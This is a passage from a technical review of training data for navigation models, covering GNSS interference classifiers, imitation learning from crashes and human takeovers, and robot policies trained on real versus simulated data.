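| Training site | Tested at the community house | Tested at the parking lot |
|---|---|---|
| Community house | 99.56% | 37.19% |
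| Parking lot | 14.65% | 97.08% |
| Both | 99.48% | 97.08% |

A classifier trained at one site was nearly useless at the other, even though both sites provided real outdoor recordings from the same event, made with the same equipment. With the antenna array, accuracy was 17.01% when the classifier was trained at the community house and tested at the parking lot, and 3.55% in the other direction.

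Part of this collapse was inevitable because the organisers transmitted different signals at the two sites. They transmitted no chirps or triangular sweeps at the community house, so a classifier trained there could not identify them. These types make up 1,798 of the 2,663 samples in the array's test recordings from the parking lot, which limited the community-house classifier to a best possible score of about 32%. It scored 17%, so it was right about half the time on the types it had seen in training. Some of the counted errors are also minor, since a classifier that called a chirp a "sweep" would be marked wrong even though its answer was nearly right.

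The estimates of signal strength are better evidence of poor transfer, because signals of every type have a strength. A version of the single-antenna model trained at the community house estimated strength there with an error of 1.18 decibels. At the parking lot the error was 17.66 decibels, or a factor of nearly 60 in power. A vehicle that used this estimate to decide how far to trust its GNSS receiver could trust it far too much or too little.

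The high scores within each site may be inflated. Heublein and colleagues don't say whether they kept all snapshots from one transmission on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier may have partly relied on recognizing transmissions from its training data.

All eight classes are also types of interference, so the scores don't measure false alarms on clean signals. For navigation, telling clean signals from bad ones may matter more than naming the type of interference, because a drone should rely less on its receiver whether the interference is a chirp or noise.

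### From the laboratory and the simulator to Norway

The Fraunhofer team also trained classifiers on older data sets and tested them on the Jammertest recordings from both sites:

| Training data | Receiver | Correct type at Jammertest |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor hall, three amplifier configurations | Single antenna | 53.8%, 83.2% and 57.4% |
| Indoor hall with a signal repeater | Single antenna | 47.3% |
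| Open field | Single antenna | 79.1% |
| Indoor hall | Array | 45.0% |
| Open field | Array | 67.0% |
| Computer simulation | Simulated array | 37.8% |

With the array, training outdoors was clearly better than training in the hall, but with the single antenna, the best indoor data set beat the open field by about four points. The amplifier configuration made a difference of almost 30 points, so a developer might gain more by matching the laboratory equipment to the vehicle's receiver than by moving outdoors.

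The open-field recordings did much better than the indoor ones when the model also had to learn the signal's bandwidth and strength, with 82.2% accuracy against 50.4% for the best indoor data set. But Heublein and colleagues had to map about 310 fine classes in the indoor recordings onto the few used for Jammertest. They think this mismatch lowered the indoor score, so the 32-point gap doesn't measure the value of outdoor recording alone.

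The simulated data came from Wielenberg and colleagues, who modelled radio waves bouncing around an industrial hall with metal walls. Their own network, trained on this data, correctly classified 99.89% of the simulated test samples. The 37.8% at Jammertest therefore looks like a large simulation-to-reality gap, the loss of performance when a model trained in a simulator is used on real-world data.

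Much of that loss may have little to do with simulation, though. The simulation modelled an indoor hall and covered six types of jamming but no spoofing, whereas Jammertest took place outdoors. The simulated receiver resembled the four-element array, with the same bandwidth and snapshots of about the same length. The closest real counterpart is therefore the array in the indoor hall, whose recordings gave only 45.0%. On this comparison, replacing simulated signals with real ones added about seven points, while moving the real array from the hall to an open field added 22.

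These differences are rough guides, because the data sets also differ in their classes and sizes, but they make it hard to argue that real recordings are better in general. A classifier trained on real signals at the community house scored 37.19% at the parking lot, about the same as the simulator-trained classifier scored on both sites combined. Real data seem to help when they resemble the conditions of use, and a good laboratory can sometimes match those conditions more closely than a field recording from a dissimilar site.

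### How much field data would be enough

The Fraunhofer studies don't directly test how many field recordings a developer with plenty of laboratory data should add. Training on data from both Jammertest sites restored the accuracy, but it used the full training portion from each. The 91% from pooling highway and indoor data also came from large data sets.

The 2025 study shows that a small amount of field data can give poor results. In one experiment, the researchers gave the network labels for only 10% of the highway recordings and let it guess the rest. It mostly predicted clean signals. Interference was rare, so that 10% would have contained only about 20 examples of it. Twenty deliberate drives with a jammer might provide more useful training data than weeks of recording ordinary traffic.

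Field recordings without labels may also help. Domain adaptation methods train a network on labelled data from one source while making its internal representation of unlabelled data from another source statistically similar to that of the labelled data. The team used these methods to adapt detectors from the hall to the highway, using recordings from a cheap sensor and two classes, clean and jammed. The best reached about 90% accuracy. But if interference was as rare in these recordings as in the snapshots from the same highway, a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored higher.

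The researchers also randomly flipped and zoomed the pictures of the radio spectrum, added noise and changed the brightness. This improved results when training and test data came from different sources, but not when the network had already trained on all of those sources. The changes apparently provided some of the variety that extra recordings would have added.

### Weighing a false position against other sensors

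Many vehicles combine their sensors with a Kalman filter. It predicts the vehicle's next position from its motion, compares this with a new measurement and moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. In one dimension, the fraction it moves is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and R is the variance of the measurement.

In an invented example, a vehicle is 100 metres along a road, and the filter correctly predicts this with an uncertainty of 2 metres. The GNSS receiver reports 110 metres. If the receiver is jammed and reports an uncertainty of 20 metres, the Kalman gain K is about 0.01 and the estimate moves by only 10 centimetres. If the receiver is spoofed and reports an uncertainty of 2 metres, K is 0.5 and the estimate moves by 5 metres. The reported position is equally wrong in both cases, but the filter gives the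 spoofed position far more weight because its reported uncertainty is lower.

A fusion model can learn such weights if its training data contain the right failures. Total loss of GNSS is easy to add. The developer takes a recording of an ordinary drive with a clean signal, deletes the GNSS channel for a minute at a time, and trains the model to keep track of the vehicle's position. The deleted readings can serve as the correct answers. Training on a real outage would add little, because jamming leaves the camera images and motion measurements unchanged.

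The frozen phone is an exception because it kept reporting the same position. A model trained only with deleted readings would never have seen a position that stays still while the car moves. A developer who knows about this fault can simulate it with one line of code that repeats the last reading instead of deleting it. The road test was valuable because a single recording was enough to show what to simulate.

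Partial loss is harder to imitate. A developer could use the formula for q_jammed to calculate how much the signal should weaken, then add random errors to the position. If each error is independent, a filter can average them away within seconds, whereas a real receiver might be off in the same direction for much longer. Heublein and colleagues also cite Enneking and colleagues, who found that the frequency overlap κ doesn't capture all the distortions in a receiver's tracking. Satellite systems can also react differently to interference. In one indoor test, stronger interference reduced the number of Galileo satellites in view, while the counts for GPS and GLONASS, the Russian system, rose.

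Simulating spoofing requires even more guesswork. A developer can easily write a false route into a clean recording, but must also decide how the receiver's satellite count, signal strengths and reported uncertainty would change. If the invented values are too tidy, the model may learn to detect the simulation and miss a real attack. Field recordings of spoofing would help. The Jammertest data set has labelled examples, but it consists of radio recordings, so a fusion model would also need camera and motion data from a vehicle at the trial.

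### Camera and motion sensors with added noise

*Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Navigation* (Alaba and Motai, 2026) uses artificial degradation to study a related problem. Its model combines data from a camera and an inertial measurement unit, which records acceleration and rotation, but has no GNSS input. The data come from KITTI, a well-known set of recordings from a car.

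The inertial sensor delivers 100 measurements a second, ten times as many as the camera, but small errors in them accumulate into a growing position error. The camera can correct this drift as long as it has a clear view of distinct features. The model extracts numerical features from both sensors and combines them as

fused = w × inertial + (1 − w) × visual

The weight w changes with the estimated uncertainty of each sensor. If the camera picture becomes unreliable, w should rise so that the inertial data count for more.

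To teach the model to estimate uncertainty, Alaba and Motai use a training loss with terms of the form

exp(−σ) × L + σ

where L is the squared error in position or rotation and σ is the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. A large σ makes the error count for less but adds a penalty of its own. For a given error, the total is smallest when σ equals the natural logarithm of L, so the model does best by reporting high uncertainty where its errors are large.

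This only works if large errors occur during training. A model trained only on clean recordings would have little chance to learn to recognise a bad sensor, and its confidence might stay high when one failed. Alaba and Motai therefore added noise to the data in both training and testing. They report that their method had much smaller trajectory errors than the methods they compared it with.

Because they used noise in both training and testing, the test shows how well the model handles a kind of degradation it has trained on. It doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar fault, such as a camera that freezes the way the phone's position did. The comparison with other methods can't isolate the benefit of training with noise, because the models also differ in design.

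## Learning from crashes, human takeovers and near-failures

A navigation model can get into trouble through its own steering errors, even in clear weather with no jamming, noise or frozen sensors. Recordings of good driving rarely cover such situations because good drivers stay out of them. Developers can fill the gap with recordings of crashes or of an expert getting the vehicle out of trouble. Controlled experiments support using expert recoveries, but the best-known work on crashes did not test what the crash recordings added.

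### How small errors compound

A policy trained by behaviour cloning has no examples of how to correct its own errors, because the expert it copies never made them. One small error can therefore take the policy into an unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the share of steps at which the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert encountered. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a step that the robot spends stuck against a wall. The policy's expected cost over the run then exceeds the expert's by at most

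T²ε

If ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to 100, which is the maximum cost of a 100-step run. A policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time could therefore still fail at every step. An average error rate of 1% over 100 steps means one error per run, and if that error always comes at the first step and the robot never recovers, the run costs 100. If the errors are spread evenly over the run and the robot still never recovers, the expected cost is about 37. If each error affected only the step on which it occurred, the expected cost would be 1.

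T²ε is a worst case, and many policies do better because a robot slightly off course still sees something familiar. But the argument explains why more demonstrations of good driving may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track with no barriers. Each new lap by the human expert looked much like the previous ones, and the kart kept falling off the track however many laps they added.

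### How DAgger works

DAgger supplies the missing corrections by asking the expert what to do in situations the learner got into. After each round, the developer adds the expert's answers to the earlier data and retrains the policy on all of it. In the simplest version, the expert steers only in the first round. After that, the learner keeps control even when the expert disagrees, so the data include what happens after its mistakes.

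Ross and colleagues bound the extra cost of a policy trained this way by roughly

uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The full bound also includes a constant that does not grow with T. Leaving that constant out, the bound on the extra cost is u when ε = 0.01 and T = 100. If the expert can always get back on course in five steps, the extra cost is about 5 instead of 100. But if one mistake at the start can wreck the vehicle, u is 100 and the bound is no better than before. DAgger's theoretical advantage therefore depends on the expert being able to correct mistakes.

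Comparing 5 with 100 also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε means different things in the two formulas. In the second, it is the error rate in situations that the learners reached, which are more varied and probably harder to get right. The guarantee assumes that one policy can do well in all of them. It also assumes many rounds of training, with plenty of data in each, and a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks generally lack.

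Above all, DAgger requires an expert that can give the right action in any state the learner reaches. A planning program with full access to a simulator can do this easily, but it is much harder for a person, who would have to judge the right steering angle for a car that doesn't respond to their steering.

On the kart track, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 samples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. Ross and colleagues also trained a policy to play a version of Super Mario Bros., using a planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies learned to get free, but the early rounds collected a lot of data of Mario stuck in the same place. Withdrawing the expert gradually instead of after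 the first round slightly raised the average distance per stage, from 2,980 to 3,030 out of a possible 4,200 or so. The researchers suspect that the expert's occasional help made the data more varied.

### Recoveries from near-collisions

Eguchi, Honda and colleagues (2026), in *ReVNM*, tested recovery data on a robot that navigates using a fixed surveillance camera instead of an onboard one. Obstacles can block the surveillance camera's view of the floor around the robot. A network called exo2ego therefore takes a depth image made from the surveillance view and predicts the depth image an onboard camera would have produced. The policy uses both images to choose the next five waypoints. A separate controller follows these waypoints and uses a laser scanner to avoid nearby obstacles.

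All the training data came from a simulator that generated random arrangements of pillars and walls. The expert, a conventional route planner called Nav2, keeps well clear of obstacles, so its routes rarely show what to do near one. To get such examples, the researchers let the policy drive until it came close to an obstacle or got stuck, recorded the expert driving out, and retrained the policy with these recoveries included. They did this twice. About 5,000 of the 50,000 training episodes were recoveries.

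They then tested versions trained with and without the recoveries in three simulated environments. Random Pillar used new layouts from the same generator as the training data, while Book Store and Warehouse were realistic scenes absent from training. Each environment had 250 trials, and a trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 60 seconds without a collision. The researchers also calculated path-weighted success, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives less credit for a long detour. These are some of the results:

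| Version of the model | Environment | Measure | Without recoveries | With recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Warehouse | Success rate | 43% | 70% |
| No exo2ego | Book Store | Success rate | 44% | 84% |
| Full model | Book Store | Path-weighted success | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| No exo2ego | Book Store | Path-weighted success | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| True depth image from the robot | Book Store | Path-weighted success | 0.64 | 0.78 |

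Eguchi and colleagues report that the recoveries improved both measures for every version in every environment, with the largest gains in cluttered scenes. With recoveries, the full model succeeded in 88% of trials in both Random Pillar and Book Store, and in 70% of trials in Warehouse.

The gain varied a lot. For the full model in Book Store, the path-weighted score rose only from 0.59 to 0.65, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. Without exo2ego, the score nearly doubled. The predicted depth image and the recovery data may partly have the same effect, since both help a robot that is close to an obstacle.

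The recoveries also improved exo2ego, which was trained on the same data as the policy. Without them, it could fail to depict an obstacle directly in front of the robot. But the improvement in exo2ego can't explain the whole gain, because the version without exo2ego and the version with a true depth image improved too. The policy must also have become better at choosing waypoints.

The researchers don't say whether they replaced the missing recoveries with ordinary episodes, so the version without recoveries may have had about 10% less data. That difference seems far too small to explain a gain of 27 points in Warehouse. The 250 trials also reuse ten pairs of start and goal and five camera positions, so they are less informative than 250 independent trials.

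This experiment covers only the simulator row of the two-by-two comparison of source and content. Difficult situations helped there even though they were all simulated. But the experiment changed both how difficult the situations were and who got the robot into them. To separate these effects, a third version could learn from recoveries that start at random positions near obstacles. If it did equally well, the learner's own mistakes would have no special value, and a developer could skip the rounds of letting the policy drive.

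Eguchi and colleagues also tested the full model, without further training, on a different, real robot in an office. It succeeded in 19 of 25 runs among scattered obstacles and in all five runs past a wall with a narrow gap. They didn't test a version without recovery data on this robot, so the benefit of that data on a real robot remains unmeasured.

### Turning collisions into labels

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta deliberately crashed a real drone to collect data. The cheap drone, fitted with a protective hull, flew in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and set off again. It collided 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flight, about once every 12.5 seconds.

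The drone's accelerometer detected each impact, so nobody had to label the pictures by hand. Pictures from the start of a flight counted as safe for flying straight ahead, those from just before the impact counted as unsafe, and the researchers discarded the ones in between. They trained a network to tell the two apart, then let it fly the drone and collected more collisions where it failed. In use, the network classified the whole camera picture and its left and right parts. The drone flew on if the way ahead looked safe and otherwise turned towards the safer side.

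Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone in six indoor spaces, two of which it had seen in training. It flew an average of 22 to 115 metres before a collision, depending on the space. A drone steered by a depth-estimation network flew 3 to 26 metres, and one that simply flew straight in the best available direction covered 3 to 6 metres. Human pilots, who saw only the drone's camera picture, flew farther than the trained drone in four of the six spaces.

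None of these comparisons shows how much the crashes themselves helped. The depth network was trained on different pictures for a different task, and the researchers didn't train a version of their own network without collision data. An unsafe picture shows an object at close range and would look much the same if the drone had stopped just short of it, so a drone with a range sensor could have collected most of these pictures without hitting anything.

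Glass is probably an exception. In the corridor with glass doors, the trained drone averaged 27.9 metres and the depth-guided one averaged 3.1. Depth sensors also work poorly on transparent objects, so they would have mislabelled the pictures, whereas a collision with a door clearly shows that it is there. This is a good argument for real crashes, but only for obstacles that sensors miss.

A yes-or-no label also discards information about how close the collision was. *Collision Replay* (2021), a project on learning the shape of a scene from collisions, compares a model trained on several distance categories with one trained on near-or-far labels. The model with finer labels did slightly better. It scored 0.86 against 0.85 at predicting whether a collision was at most two steps away, and 0.66 against 0.62 at eight steps, on a scale that penalises both missed and false warnings.

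### A sidewalk robot and its supervisor

Few developers can crash their vehicles thousands of times, but many already pay someone to prevent crashes. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used this supervision as training data. A person followed a small wheeled robot along residential sidewalks and switched off its autonomy (a "disengagement") when it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway. The person then steered it back to the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again. The data set covered 17.4 kilometres and contained 1,926 disengagements.

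A network learned from these data to predict how likely a disengagement was, given the current camera image and a planned series of steering commands. The robot compared many such series, carried out the first command of the one with the lowest predicted risk, then planned again. Only about 5% of the recorded points were disengagements, so to keep them from being too rare in a training batch, the researchers had half of the samples in each batch end in one.

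On 2.3 kilometres of unfamiliar sidewalk, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement. A behaviour-cloning policy averaged 13.4 metres, and a method based on reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, averaged 2.0 metres.

All three methods learned from the same data set, which was poorly suited to cloning. The robot had collected the data under the control of imperfect policies, including earlier versions of the three methods, which drove only nine metres on average between disengagements. Kahn and colleagues left out the data within two metres of each disengagement when they trained the cloning policy, so it mostly copied the better parts of mediocre driving. Unsurprisingly, it drove only slightly farther than the policies that had collected the data. A policy trained on 17.4 kilometres of skilled human steering would have been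 a stronger baseline.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran their robot on another 1.3 kilometres of sidewalk, trained it further on the recording, and ran it again on the same stretch. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. These averages are based on few disengagements, about 13 before the extra training and about six after it. The robot had also trained on the same sidewalk it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that it would do better on another.

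### What to avoid and what to do

A recording of a failure shows that one series of actions ended badly in one situation, but not which other actions would have worked. A policy that copied the recording would learn to crash, so the developer has to use it as an example of what to avoid. Gandhi's drone and Kahn's robot both needed a second component that proposed alternatives and rejected those the network rated as dangerous. This works well if the vehicle has few options, such as turning left or right, or if a planner can compare thousands of them quickly.

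A policy can directly copy the action that worked in a recovery, but a single recovery doesn't show how bad the alternatives were or whether a gentler correction would have been enough.

A human takeover can serve as a warning, a demonstration to copy, or both. Kahn and colleagues used the moment of disengagement as a warning but didn't train their robot to copy the supervisor's steering back to the sidewalk. *TakeAD* (2025), which describes a training method for self-driving cars, uses takeovers in both ways. The policy first learns to copy the expert's actions after a takeover, then learns to prefer those actions to others. Copying comes first because a policy that can't yet produce the right action gains little from learning to prefer it.

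Even when a takeover ends well, what a policy can learn from it depends on what the person was trying to do. A driver who brakes to a halt in front of a cyclist demonstrates how to stay safe, but not how to get past the cyclist. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, treats withdrawing to safety as a different training signal from recovering and continuing the task. It recommends recording what triggered each takeover, what the policy proposed, what the person did instead and how the takeover ended.

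These distinctions limit what a developer could do with battlefield video. The method used for Gandhi's drone works only if collisions are mistakes, but many Ukrainian drones are meant to hit things, so automatic labels would mark a successful strike as a navigation failure. When a jammed drone is lost, there is usually no recovery for a model to copy.

### Drivers who take over too late or too soon

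Cars with automated driving systems provide many real examples of human takeovers, so nobody has to stage them. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after the driver or safety tester intervened.

Simply copying these recordings can teach a driving model bad habits. The model learns by predicting the car's path over the next few seconds. If the driver took over late, the recorded path contains the system's mistake followed by a hurried correction, and a model that copies it learns to react late. If the takeover was unnecessary, the model learns to abandon a manoeuvre that was going fine.

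To avoid this, the researchers built alternative paths for the moments before each takeover. They made the driver's correction start 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and added variations on the paths the system had considered. A second network, trained on ordinary driving and on the takeovers, scored all of these. If the best alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it became the new training target. This happened for about a third of the targets in the six seconds before takeovers. Otherwise, the model still learned from the recorded path.

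They tested three versions of the model in computer reconstructions of real takeover scenes that they had kept out of training:

| Version | All 587 scenes | Another car cuts in | Left turn across oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.87% | 86.94% | 42.55% |
| Trained to copy the recordings | 75.30% | 84.90% | 63.83% |
| Trained on the adjusted paths | 81.60% | 92.65% | 72.34% |

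Copying helped overall, but the model did slightly worse when another car cut in, losing about five scenes. It also did slightly worse at passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic, where its success rate fell from 40.82% to 38.78%, or about one scene. Both losses may be due to chance. The gap between copying and adjusting is much larger, at 37 scenes, and the comparison is fair because both versions had the same starting model, recordings and training budget.

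The gain over the deployed model is harder to attribute to the takeovers, because that model had no additional training. To isolate the takeovers' effect, Ren and colleagues would have needed to compare against a version trained for equally long on recordings of uneventful driving. All the test scenes also came from takeovers, so the tests couldn't show whether the model got worse at everyday driving. The other cars in the reconstructions followed their recorded paths whatever the tested car did, which makes it hard to judge manoeuvres that depend on another driver giving way.

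The deployed model passed 71% of the scenes, although a person had intervened in every one. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary. The test may also have been too lenient, because it checked mainly for collisions and valid output, while more than a third of the original takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on takeovers in a simulator by an expert program that had complete information about the simulated traffic. The program took over when the model failed to brake for half a second, when a collision was a second away, or when the car was stuck in dense traffic. Adding these takeovers to the training data raised the share of routes completed without a violation from 64.84% to 68.52%, a gain of about eight of the 220 test routes. Here too, the comparison model had no additional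 training.

The researchers also varied the proportion of takeover data. The model did best when about 20% of its training samples came from takeovers and the seconds before them, and the rest from ordinary driving. Larger shares made it gradually worse, and it did worst when it trained on takeover data alone. A developer who buys failure data therefore still needs a lot of ordinary driving data.

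### The cost and danger of collecting failures

Gandhi could afford to crash the drone because it was small and its hull was cheap to replace. Developers who can't risk a crash, such as those testing a delivery van, need a person to take over first, but then they never find out whether the vehicle would have crashed. A takeover therefore records a person's prediction of failure, which may be wrong.

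Training also takes up a person's time, and Kahn and colleagues call the constant supervision of their robot "both tedious and costly". Supervision is most demanding at the start. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle learned to drive from scratch with a human ready to intervene. For the first 10,000 steps it behaved almost at random, and the human had to take over frequently. It completed its route without help only after about 80,000 steps. Starting with a policy trained in a simulator or on ordinary recordings would avoid much of this early danger.

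Developers can also save time by recording only the difficult parts. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compares short interventions with additional full demonstrations on seven robot-arm tasks. The interventions led to a higher average success rate with about 74% less additional recording. The system handed control back to the policy as soon as the robot returned to a familiar state, because longer recordings would mostly have shown what the policy could already do. Navigation may well be similar, since most of a long drive is uneventful.

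Another option is to recreate a failure and have a person try to recover from it. *FailPoint-X* (2026) applies this to robot manipulation. An operator starts from several moments around the onset of a recorded failure and tries to complete the task. Operators can retry until they succeed, and only the successful attempts, about nine in ten, enter the data set. The failed attempts would matter more for a car, because a policy trained only on successful recoveries may learn to attempt a recovery where it should have slowed down much earlier.

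Simulators make it easier to learn from failures. Eguchi's simulated robot could get stuck as often as necessary, and a planner freed it without human help. But the only failures it could have were those that pillars, walls and a simulated robot can produce. It could not encounter a glass door, for example, unless a programmer thought to add one.

Real failures also take longer to collect as a vehicle improves. Kahn's robot had 1,926 disengagements in six hours because the policies steering it failed every nine metres. At 87.5 metres between failures, collecting the same number would take about 168 kilometres, or 58 hours of walking behind the robot.

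## One robot policy trained on real and on simulated data

A policy trained in a simulator learns from computer-generated images and then has to navigate a real building. To test how well this works, Suomela and colleagues trained one policy design, called FAINT, on real recordings and on simulated ones, and ran the resulting versions on the same real robot. Earlier researchers had measured how much worse simulator-trained navigation policies perform in the real world but, according to Suomela and colleagues, hadn't compared them with policies trained on real data.

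### Following a route of photographs

Before each test, a person drives the robot along the route by remote control while it saves a camera picture every five seconds, or about every 1.5 metres. These pictures are its only map. When the robot repeats the route alone, one program compares the current view with the saved pictures and picks the next one as a target. FAINT then chooses waypoints towards the place where the robot took that picture. Suomela and colleagues chose this task because it has unusually large real datasets.

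FAINT first passes each picture through an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numerical features. The encoder, Theia, is a small network that imitates several large vision models, including one that matches pictures with text and one that estimates depth. Those models learned from huge collections of photographs. Suomela and colleagues froze the encoder, keeping its parameters fixed while the rest of FAINT learned to navigate, so the encoder couldn't adapt to the quirks of the simulator's graphics. If the encoder produces similar features for a simulated doorway and a real one, what FAINT learns about the simulated doorway also applies to the real one.

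The next component uses a mechanism called cross-attention to link matching parts of the goal picture and the current view. If a pillar stands at the left of the current view but in the centre of the goal picture, the robot probably has to turn left. In the simulator, FAINT succeeded in 90% of runs with this component and 75% without it. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) describes a similar effect in another system, DEBiT, whose cross-attention layers learn to match parts of two pictures if suitably pretrained.

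### Five real datasets and 800 simulated interiors

The real training set contains 1.2 million frames from five public datasets, or about 83 hours of driving at four frames a second. *ExAug* (2022) describes two of these datasets. GO Stanford has 10 hours of remote-controlled driving through campus buildings, and RECON has 30 hours of off-road driving. TartanDrive is also off-road. In *TartanDrive 2.0*, Sivaprakasam, Maheshwari and colleagues (2024) call it one of the largest datasets of its kind. The other two, SACSoN and SCAND, record driving among people. Much of the real data therefore looks very different from the indoor test routes.

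Shah, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Exploration for Open-World Navigation with Latent Goal Models*, recorded RECON without an expert driver. They let a robot wander at random in many places over 18 months, with GPS and a laser scanner as safety controls. Such recordings can still be used for behaviour cloning because researchers can choose the goals afterwards. Suomela and colleagues took a moment from a recording, picked an image from up to ten frames later as the goal, and treated the path the robot had taken as the correct one. That path shows one way to reach the goal, though it may not be a good way.

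The simulated data came from Habitat, a simulator that the researchers loaded with 800 indoor scenes. A planner that followed the shortest path to each goal served as DAgger's expert. (By the paper's formula, the learner's share of control falls from 80% in the first round to 11% in the tenth. DAgger normally works the other way round, so this may be a misprint.)

The simulator didn't carry out any of the learner's actions that would have caused a collision, so the policy practised getting out of bad positions without any crashes in its training data.

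### Results with equal and unequal amounts of data

Each version of FAINT drove 21 real routes three times. Seven routes ran through open space, seven required tight manoeuvres, such as turning into a narrow gap or looping around a pillar, and seven led through clutter, with several turns in a row and little room for error.

| Training data | Open space | Tight manoeuvres | Clutter | All 63 runs | Approximate 95% range |
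|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million real samples | 43% | 52% | 38% | 44% | 33–57% |
| 1.2 million simulated samples | 57% | 5% | 5% | 22% | 14–34% |
| 12 million simulated samples | 86% | 62% | 76% | 75% | 63–84% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated here from the totals, and they are too narrow because they treat all 63 runs as independent. If a route gave the same result every time, 63 runs would contain no more information than 21. The ranges would then widen to 26–65% for the real data and 53–88% for the large simulated set, and they would overlap. The correct widths are somewhere between these and the ones in the table. A route-by-route comparison would be more precise, since all three versions drove the same routes, but Suomela and colleagues give results only by category.

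With equal numbers of samples, the policy trained on real data did better only on the difficult routes. In tight manoeuvres and clutter combined, it succeeded in 19 of 42 runs, while the simulator-trained policy succeeded in 2. In open space the simulator-trained policy was slightly ahead, with 12 successes to 9. Training on ten times as much simulated data raised the number of successes on the difficult routes from 2 to 29, so the equal-sample result doesn't show that real recordings teach something about difficult situations that a simulator can't. The policy trained on the smaller simulated set often cut too close to obstacles, and more data of the same kind fixed most of that.

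These percentages don't measure how often FAINT would succeed in a typical office, because the researchers looked for routes on which at least one version succeeded and at least one failed. This is a sensible way to rank policies with limited testing time, but it makes the gaps look larger by leaving out ties, where every version succeeds or every version fails. If the versions tied on half of all routes, a 30-point gap on the other half would be a 15-point gap overall.

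### What else differed

Training used behaviour cloning on the real data and DAgger on the simulated data. The cameras and surroundings also differed. Suomela and colleagues gave the simulated camera the same 110-degree field of view as the test robot's camera, and all the simulated scenes were indoors, like the test routes. The real recordings came from several robots with different cameras, and many were made outdoors. The researchers could have made a stronger real dataset by recording 83 hours of indoor driving with the test robot.

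All these differences probably helped the simulator-trained versions. The smaller simulated set had the right camera, the right kind of building and the better training method, yet it led to a success rate of 22%, compared with 44% for the real data. Real data's advantage per sample may therefore be even larger than this gap. The larger simulated set, which reached 75%, benefited from the same differences and had ten times as many samples, so its result is weak evidence about the value of simulated pictures themselves.

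Suomela and colleagues report that training took 24 hours on four graphics processors for a run that collects 1.2 million simulated samples per round. By comparison, recording 12 million real samples at four frames a second would take about 833 hours of driving, or more than a hundred eight-hour days.

### How much practice on mistakes explains

Suomela and colleagues concede that a version trained on 12 million real samples might have matched the simulator-trained one, but they think practice on the learner's own mistakes better explains the gap. Their main evidence is a comparison of behaviour cloning with DAgger, using 12 million simulated samples. Each version drove ten real routes three times. The behaviour-cloning version succeeded in 7 of 30 runs and the DAgger version in 24.

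This is a much cleaner comparison than the one between real and simulated data, and the approximate ranges, 12–41% and 63–90%, are far apart. The two versions had done almost equally well in the simulator. Suomela and colleagues attribute the difference on the real robot to the greater unpredictability of the real world and to the errors a policy makes when real pictures differ from simulated ones. Both would make a policy drift off course more often, so it would depend more on being able to recover.

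They also noticed that the real-data version sometimes got stuck spinning in place, as one would expect of a policy that never learned to correct itself. Their explanation is therefore plausible, but practice alone can't explain the result, because the version trained on 1.2 million simulated samples had also practised and reached only 22%. A simulator-trained policy apparently needs both practice and a lot of data.

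The behaviour-cloning result also makes it harder to credit the simulator itself. Without practice, 12 million simulated samples gave a success rate of 23%, whereas 1.2 million real samples gave 44%. The routes differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that real pictures and real driving are valuable when the training method is the same.

Nobody has measured how much practice would improve the real-data version. The researchers could let that version drive in the simulator, add the planner's corrections to its real training data, retrain it and test it on the robot again. If its success rate rose from 44% to around 75%, practice would explain most of the gap. If the rate hardly changed, the cameras and surroundings would be the more likely cause. Suomela and colleagues suggest combining real data with simulated corrections in future work.

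*Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) tests a mixture of real and simulated data on a simpler task. The network takes a single picture from a cheap robot and chooses between forward, left, right and stop. Trained on 45,225 simulated images and 4,556 real ones, it chose correctly almost 91% of the time, more often than networks trained on either source alone. The real-only network was a weak baseline, though, because its classifier was trained on only 186 labelled pictures. Two of the three test sets also consisted of altered copies of real pictures, and the mixed network had trained on altered real pictures too.

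### What the image encoder contributed

Suomela and colleagues also replaced the encoder with EfficientNet, which had been trained to classify photographs, while keeping the 12 million simulated samples and DAgger. They also trained ViNT, the older navigation policy on which they based FAINT, with its own unfrozen EfficientNet encoder.

| Policy and encoder | In the simulator | On the real robot (30 runs) |
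|---|---|---|
| FAINT with Theia, as in the main experiment | 91% | 80% |
| FAINT with another version of Theia | 91% | 60% |
| FAINT with frozen EfficientNet | 79% | 13% |
| ViNT with unfrozen EfficientNet | 87% | 40% |

FAINT with a frozen EfficientNet did worst of all, so freezing alone clearly isn't what helps. The encoder's pretraining seems to matter much more. Theia draws on models for several visual tasks, so its features may capture shape and distance better than features meant for classifying images. The difference between the two versions of Theia is six runs and could be due to chance.

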